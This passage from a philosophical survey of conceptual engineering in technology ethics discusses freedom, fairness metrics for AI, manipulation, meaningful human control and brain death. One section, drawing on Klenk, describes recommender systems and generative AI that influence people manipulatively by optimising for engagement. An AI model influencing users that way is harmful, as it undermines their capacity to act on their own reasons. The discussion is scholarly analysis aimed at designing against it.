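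In the *constructive phase*, designers look for the conception that serves the function best. They can keep a current conception (conservation), design a new one (creation), or adapt one from another context (conversion). The choice can differ between contexts. Kevin Scharp, for example, wants to replace the concept of truth in theoretical work where the liar paradox causes trouble, but to conserve it in everyday life. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn that compound terms such as "digital trust" can make creation look like conversion, because the words are familiar even though nobody has yet settled what follows from applying them.

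Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply the cycle to a non-profit organisation that wants to build an alternative to Facebook or Twitter without limiting its users' freedom. If the designers adopted negative freedom as their conception, they would make the network interfere as little as possible. If they adopted positive freedom, they would help users achieve their own goals. Neither conception would require them to change the imbalance of power between the organisation and its users, so Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use the republican conception. From it they derive the norm that the network should be decentralised, and from that norm the requirement to use blockchain or another decentralisation technique.

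This last step is too quick, because decentralisation may only move unaccountable power to the people who run the servers or write the software. A centralised network with an independent appeals body might protect users better from domination. Choosing a conception therefore narrows the acceptable designs, but designers still need evidence about which would work.

### Which functions count

A concept has many effects, and the discovery phase does not determine which of them matter. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that conceptual engineers owe people a reason to accept a revised concept, and that greater precision or consistency is often not enough. He therefore ties the functions of a concept to its users' concerns, such as their needs, interests and aims. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering: For What Matters*,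 object that people's concerns can be bad, even after reflection, and that serving a bad concern well does not make a concept better.

They propose *normative functions* instead. A concept has the normative function of producing a certain effect if using the concept produces that effect in a relevant range of circumstances, and this gives its users a normative reason to have the concept. The reason can be moral, or it can concern knowledge or personal well-being. If a concept has several normative functions, the one backed by the strongest reasons should guide the engineering.

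Köhler and Veluwenkamp compare choosing a conception to designing a kitchen knife. A knife's main function is to cut food, which favours a very sharp blade, but designers should also consider users' safety. They should avoid toxic materials too, although being non-toxic is not part of a knife's function. Likewise, the conception that best serves a concept's main function may not be the best overall.

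Köhler and Veluwenkamp agree with Riggs that etiological and system functions cannot explain sameness of topic, but they argue that a revision has to preserve the reason why the concept mattered. If a new conception of free will preserves that reason, we should not worry that the words now refer to something slightly different. This is a sensible reply to Strawson, but it partly concedes his objection by allowing that the subject, in the ordinary sense, may change. It also works less well for Haslanger's cases. If the old concept of race served only to legitimise discrimination, nobody had a good reason to have it, so a revision has nothing of value to preserve.

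The proposal at least shows what kind of argument about freedom is missing. A republican has to argue that we have stronger reasons to want a concept that indicates good relations to the powerful than one that indicates which options people have. Köhler and Veluwenkamp allow that the reasons may be equally strong, in which case it may be best to keep more than one version of the concept. Liberals and republicans could then both be right about what they need the word "freedom" for.

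Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, suggests that engineers should look beyond functions to the actions, uses and thoughts that a concept makes possible or constrains for a particular user in a particular context. This could be useful for meaningful human control, because a conception of it that helps a court decide who was responsible for a crash may be of little use to a driver deciding whether to take the wheel.

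### Measuring fairness

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) apply the method to impact assessments of AI systems. An assessor can choose among many statistical measures of fairness, and mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never satisfy all of them at once. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend choosing a conception of fairness by its normative function, then deriving the measure from that conception.

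One of their examples is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. An assessor could check for *demographic parity*, which requires the bank to approve the same proportion of applicants from each group, or compare the groups' false positive rates. A false positive is a loan that the bank grants but the borrower cannot repay. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a bank that aimed at demographic parity sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because more of its members received loans they could not repay. On Rawls's conception, inequalities should benefit the worst off, so the assessor should look at the errors that harm them most. These are false positives for loans, but may be false negatives in medical diagnosis, where they leave ill people without treatment.

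Insurance shows how two conceptions of solidarity can require different measures. Suppose that drivers in one group cause an average of €400 of damage a year, and drivers in another group of the same size cause €600. Under *risk solidarity*, people share the costs of different risks, so an insurer could charge everyone €500. Under *chance solidarity*, people share costs only with others who face similar risks, so the premiums should be €400 and €600. The assessor should then check that people who pay the same premium have the same expected damages, whichever group they belong to, instead of using demographic parity, which is the wrong measure in this case.

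Buijsman and Veluwenkamp show convincingly how to derive measures from a conception, but their basis for choosing the conception is much less secure. They suggest that the main function of fairness is to guide human interactions in a way that promotes social harmony and trust. Both kinds of solidarity could do that. In their example, the reason to prefer one comes from the purpose of insurance, not from the purpose of the concept of fairness. They acknowledge that competing conceptions can lead to different results and that choosing between them will remain difficult in practice. Given this difficulty, they say assessors should at least state which conception they have adopted and why.

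### Designing against manipulation

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses the 2023 framework to ask how designers can prevent generative AI from manipulating people. On one influential conception, manipulation is hidden influence. A designer who adopts it could add disclaimers telling users how a system is trying to influence them. Klenk objects that manipulation can be obvious to its victims. Customers who want to cancel a subscription often know that the company has deliberately made cancelling tiresome. A moral objection is that this conception encourages us to make potential victims more alert when we should be regulating the manipulators.

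Klenk prefers a conception of manipulation as influence that aims to be effective, but whose method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person influenced. This *indifference* criterion can apply to a system that has no intentions. A recommender system that selects whatever keeps people watching functions manipulatively even if nobody meant to trick them. A disclaimer would not fix this, so designers would have to change what the system optimises for.

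The criterion may cover too much. Klenk mentions dressing up for a job interview as influence that does not look like manipulation, but applicants usually choose their clothes for the effect, not to reveal reasons for hiring them. One could reply that smart clothes do reveal a reason, since they show that the applicant takes the job seriously. If that reply fails, a philosopher who wants a conception to capture all and only cases of manipulation should reject the criterion. A designer might still keep it because it identifies the systems that need changing. Klenk leaves open how far such practical advantages can outweigh accuracy, and doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose between conceptions.

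## Objections: repair instead of improvement, and concepts too general to redesign

Veluwenkamp and colleagues describe their kind of conceptual engineering as *ameliorative*, meaning that it aims to improve concepts. Most writers on conceptual engineering describe the whole field this way. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, accept the description for work like Haslanger's on gender, but argue that it misses the main aim of much conceptual work on technology. They cite the 2022 paper as one of the exceptions. They argue that when a new technology disturbs people's concepts, people mainly want those concepts to keep working, an aim Hopster and Löhr call *adaptation*.

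Haslanger set out to change concepts she found unjust. People who adapt a concept, by contrast, are usually reacting to a change someone else has made, although they can also prepare for one they expect. If they do nothing, their concepts will guide them less well than before. Hopster and Löhr also focus more on networks of concepts than on single ones, because a new concept can restore order in a network without improving any of the concepts already in it. They accept that the same revision can both adapt and ameliorate, so they disagree with the usual view mainly about which aim comes first.

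### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

A *conceptual disruption* is an interruption in the normal working of a concept or group of concepts. Hopster and Löhr distinguish three kinds but do not claim that the list is complete. In a *gap*, people have no suitable concept for something new. In an *overlap*, more than one concept fits the new thing. In a *misalignment*, people have a concept for it, but using that concept works against their goals.

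Brain death is their example of a gap. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, even without significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to call these patients dead or alive, so they did not know whether surgeons could take organs for transplantation, or whether switching off the ventilator would kill the patient or let the patient die. The new concept of brain death, with ethical codes for its use, gave them an answer.

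Hopster and Löhr compare three moments to show that adopting the concept of brain death was not simply an improvement. At t1, before the ventilator, doctors had no use for the concept. At t2, they had the ventilator, and their concepts no longer sorted patients clearly into the living and the dead. At t3, they also had the new concept. Their concepts served them better at t3 than at t2, but not obviously better than at t1, when the old ones suited the patients they had.

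The overlap concerns robots that speak and behave like loving partners. On a behaviourist conception of love, that behaviour is enough. On an intention-centred conception, love also depends on what goes on inside the robot, and recent robots do not qualify. The choice could affect whether people may register a partnership with a robot, or whether a relationship with one can count as adultery. Hopster and Löhr expect the robot industry to favour the behaviourist conception because it makes the product look better. Philosophers who defend the intention-centred conception would be trying to conserve a concept, which "amelioration" does not describe well.

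Hopster and Löhr take their example of a misalignment from the debate about large language models. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4. The letter described laboratories as racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists objected that this language attributes agency to the systems, when the people who build them are the ones accountable. Hopster and Löhr read the objection as a charge of misalignment, because calling a language model an agent makes it easier for its developers to avoid responsibility.

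This diagnosis depends on a link between agency and responsibility, which Hopster and Löhr themselves weaken by suggesting that an agent may also need a human-like capacity to respond to reasons before anyone can hold it responsible. If so, one can call a language model an agent and still blame only the company that released it. People already think this way about dogs, which act on their own but whose owners are held responsible if they bite. Changing what people infer from the word "agent" would then protect accountability just as well as reserving the word for humans, and people could keep calling AI systems agents, as they now routinely do.

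The three cases in the 2022 paper are also misalignments, the word Veluwenkamp and colleagues used a year earlier for a mismatch between an operative conception and the moral features of a new situation. They set the ventilator aside as a different sort of problem, so the 2022 proposal does not try to cover the case that best supports Hopster and Löhr's argument.

### Repair and improvement in the 2022 cases

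Control nevertheless fits their account well. At t1, drivers steered ordinary cars, and the physical ability to intervene was a fairly good guide to who was responsible for an accident. Automated cars made it an unreliable guide at t2, and meaningful human control is supposed to restore the link between control and responsibility at t3. The new conception would not have improved matters at t1, when the simpler one worked well enough. The conception changes so that it can keep serving the same function.

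The case of critical thinking is less clear. Veluwenkamp and colleagues think that the individualistic post-war conception failed when applied to social media. But censorship and state propaganda, which are older than social media, also make it hard to think critically. If critical thinking depends partly on the environment now, it did in 1950 too, so the older conception was already defective and social media would only have exposed the defect.

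The same holds for freedom if the republicans are right. On their view, a slave with a kindly master was unfree long before Facebook existed, so freedom as non-interference was already defective at t1, and replacing it is an improvement. Only someone who accepts freedom as non-domination for digital technologies alone could call the revision an adaptation.

Whether a revision is called repair or improvement affects how much it has to achieve. If the aim is repair, a new conception of control succeeds once it lets us assign responsibility for driverless cars as well as the old one did for ordinary cars. Veluwenkamp and colleagues ask for the best conception available, which may be a higher standard.

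Repairing a concept also makes sense only if its old function was worth keeping. The contraceptive pill disrupted a sexual morality built around chastity. Someone who wanted only to keep that morality working might have looked for a conception of chastity that still regulated women's behaviour when pregnancy was no longer a risk. Hopster and Löhr understand a concept's function, roughly, as what matters to people about it, and in 1965 many people cared that chastity regulated women's behaviour. Veluwenkamp could reply with the account of normative functions that he and Köhler published in 2024, on which a function counts only if it gives people a good reason to have the concept. Someone repairing concepts who accepted this condition would first have to judge which ones are worth having, and repair would then differ much less from amelioration.

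In practice the two sides have worked together. Hopster, Löhr, Köhler and Veluwenkamp edited a special issue in 2024. Their editorial, *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, defines conceptual engineering as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts, which leaves open whether the aim is to improve them. A year later, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp again described conceptual engineering as evaluating and then improving words and concepts.

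### Generic and specific concepts

Even if philosophers agree on the aim, some concepts may be too general for anyone to redesign. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, Van de Poel (2025) thinks this is true of control, freedom, nature and responsibility. He calls them *generic* concepts, because people use them in many contexts or for many purposes. A *specific* concept, such as meaningful human control, has a clear function in a particular practice and often comes from experts. The difference is a matter of degree. Democratic control, for example, is more specific than control but more generic than democratic electoral control.

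One of van de Poel's four arguments is that designers need to know what a concept is for, and generic concepts have too many functions. In debates about self-driving cars, the concept of control helps people reduce risks and attribute responsibility. Control engineers use it to work out which systems they can keep within acceptable limits. Political philosophers ask whether the people control their government, and Martha Nussbaum lists control over one's environment among ten basic human capabilities. No single function could guide a redesign of the concept for all these uses.

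These examples also suggest that what the 2022 paper calls the engineering conception of control is only one of several that engineers use. A thermostat controls the temperature without anyone standing by to intervene. Veluwenkamp and colleagues themselves mention "controlled explosions" in mining, which nobody can stop once they are under way.

Van de Poel next argues that nobody can redesign a generic concept in isolation. Someone designing a specific concept can hold the surrounding concepts fixed and make the new one fit them, just as the designer of an electrical appliance can treat the power supply as fixed. But a new concept of control in general would also change what people mean by responsibility, democracy, agency and autonomy.

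His other two arguments concern the *implementation problem* and the *authority problem*. The implementation problem, which Cappelen raised for all concepts, is that conceptual engineers have little power over what words mean. Van de Poel thinks it is much worse for generic concepts, because people in many contexts would have to change their usage and much of the meaning is tacit. The authority problem, which Queloz raised, is to explain why anyone should accept a concept from a conceptual engineer. Professionals have some standing to revise a concept that belongs to their profession and has a clear function, as the International Astronomical Union did with "planet", but nobody has that standing for liberty. Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty that would reduce its conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this suppressed a real political disagreement. Van de Poel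 agrees with Williams that such disagreements belong in politics, and he thinks a liberal democracy should not let its government settle them by redefining the concept.

Generic concepts can still change. Van de Poel contrasts designing a car with intervening in a transport system, which already exists and no designer controls. He reads Haslanger's definitions of gender and race similarly, as political tools that shock people into noticing injustice. On this reading, she is not proposing a new everyday meaning for "woman", so the survival of the old meaning does not show that her project failed.

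### Brain death as a local repair

Van de Poel uses brain death to show how a new specific concept can deal with a disruption of generic ones. The ventilator made it unclear how to apply the concepts of life and death. The Harvard committee that proposed the concept of brain death wanted to settle how doctors should treat comatose patients and when surgeons could take organs, and it did not work out a general account of life or death. Anaesthesiologists had asked Pope Pius XII in 1957 whether a patient whose circulation depended on artificial respiration was dead, and he had referred the question back to the medical profession. Van de Poel takes this as further evidence that the dispute was about death in a narrow medical context.

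On a rival reading, experts responded in two steps, first changing the meaning of "death" and then introducing brain death as a separate category. Van de Poel replies that any change in the concept of death was a side effect and probably affected only the medical concept. He adds that doctors soon adopted the concept of brain death, while people who thought the committee was redefining death in general were less enthusiastic.

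The committee cannot have separated its concept completely from the concept of death, though. As van de Poel says, people considered it immoral and illegal to take organs for transplant from patients who were still alive. The concept of brain death could solve that problem only if brain-dead patients counted as dead. Meaningful human control also depends on other people's judgements, because the concept is useful only if they accept that a person who has such control is a proper candidate for blame. Experts can design a specific concept without redesigning the generic ones around it, but they still need people outside their profession to accept the inferences that connect the two.

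### Local revision as a reply

The 2022 paper already contains an answer to van de Poel on control, because Veluwenkamp and colleagues recommend meaningful human control only for autonomous systems. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp likewise make the choice of a conception depend on where people will use it. People could therefore revise fairness for one domain without redesigning it in general. A conception of fairness for the law might prioritise consistent procedures and equality before the law, while one for health care might emphasise equitable access to services.

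Veluwenkamp and colleagues open their paper with a more difficult example, European disputes about which ways of altering a genome count as natural. They suggest that many such problems call for conceptual engineering. Nature is one of van de Poel's generic concepts, but lawmakers could still define a specific concept for regulating gene editing, much as the Harvard committee did for comatose patients, and leave the general idea of nature alone.

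Freedom is harder to defend, because Veluwenkamp and colleagues leave open whether non-domination is the best conception everywhere. Although van de Poel lists freedom as non-domination among the specific concepts, he elsewhere describes the 2022 paper's treatment of freedom as a more general revision, and his own criterion supports that description. He says that specific concepts can usually coexist, whereas conceptions of the same concept compete, and he classifies Rawls's justice as fairness as a conception. Freedom as non-domination competes with freedom as non-interference, just as Rawls's principles compete with libertarian ones. It is therefore a conception of a generic concept, and the argument about authority applies to it fully.

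Van de Poel similarly describes meaningful human control both as a specific concept and as a new conception of control. If it is a separate concept, it can coexist with operational control and engineers may go on using both, but then critics who say that its proponents have changed the topic are partly right. Veluwenkamp needs it to compete with operational control, because he wants engineers to stop relying on operational control when they design for responsibility. He could say that the two compete for that task and coexist everywhere else. This would also answer, for control, the question in the title of Löhr's 2023 article, whether disruptive technologies change our concepts or just our conceptions. The answer would be that the conception changes for one kind of machine, while people keep a general concept of control that lets them compare a car's designers with a government's voters.

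### Putting a conception into use

Veluwenkamp addresses implementation in *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025). According to van de Poel, he suggests implementing new concepts in specific contexts such as engineering design. A manufacturer that adopts meaningful human control has to build cars that respond to the right reasons and make sure that someone is in a position to answer for them, but it does not have to persuade drivers to use the word "control" differently.

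Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's second route is through impact assessments, in which they want assessors to turn a conception into a composite metric by weighting its main attributes. They mention a medical algorithm, in use from at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with the same symptoms, so Black patients received less help. An assessor with a metric for equitable access could have detected the disparity without first getting hospitals or patients to agree on what fairness is.

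These routes suit some conceptions better than others. A network whose owners cannot interfere arbitrarily protects its users even if they know nothing about republicanism. The main function of meaningful human control, however, is to attribute responsibility, and courts, insurers and the public do most of that. Engineers can implement the new conception in a car, but it won't serve this function unless lawyers adopt it too. If a jury thinks that anyone who could have braked was in control, it may blame the driver however carefully the manufacturer has followed the new conception.

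The 2025 paper also makes the proposal about control more precise. In the definition that van de Poel quotes, a person has meaningful human control over a system if and only if the system tracks the person's reasons and its design makes the tracing condition apply to that person. These conditions are now sufficient for control by definition, so a critic has to ask whether such control is enough for responsibility. In this context, Veluwenkamp also gives control a second function, which is to reduce the risks we expose others to. The two functions can conflict. For example, a car that keeps learning after its sale may cause fewer accidents but make it harder to find anyone responsible for those that still happen. Even a specific concept can therefore leave designers with a choice that its functions do not settle.

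### Who may decide

Design reduces the need for people's agreement, which gets around the implementation problem but makes the authority problem worse. Users who dislike the conception of freedom built into a social network can't ignore it as they could a philosopher's definition. They can only leave, and they may not know that anyone chose it. Van de Poel thinks that conceptual engineers who redesign a generic concept without consulting the people who use it may be misusing their authority. His reasoning seems to apply equally to designers who build a contested conception of such a concept into a product that millions of people use.

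Veluwenkamp relies partly on the standing of professionals for specific concepts. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp are more sceptical of expertise by itself. They discuss Z-Inspection, a method in which a large interdisciplinary group of experts works out what an AI system's values require in practice, and object that it leaves open what the experts should base their choices on. They propose justifying the choice by the concept's function. An engineer can then give doubters a reason for the choice, provided they agree on the function. People mostly agree on the function of control but not on that of freedom, so for freedom Veluwenkamp would need either an argument about the function or a procedure that gives users a say.

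Van de Poel also suggests adding a step to the usual method, in which people try out a new concept and adjust it if it works no better than the old one. Developers of meaningful human control could give lawyers and insurers descriptions of accidents and ask them to assign responsibility, some using the new conception and others using operational control. If those using the new conception still disagreed about who was to blame, or agreed on blaming people who could not have known of the danger, its designers would have reason to revise it before building it into cars.
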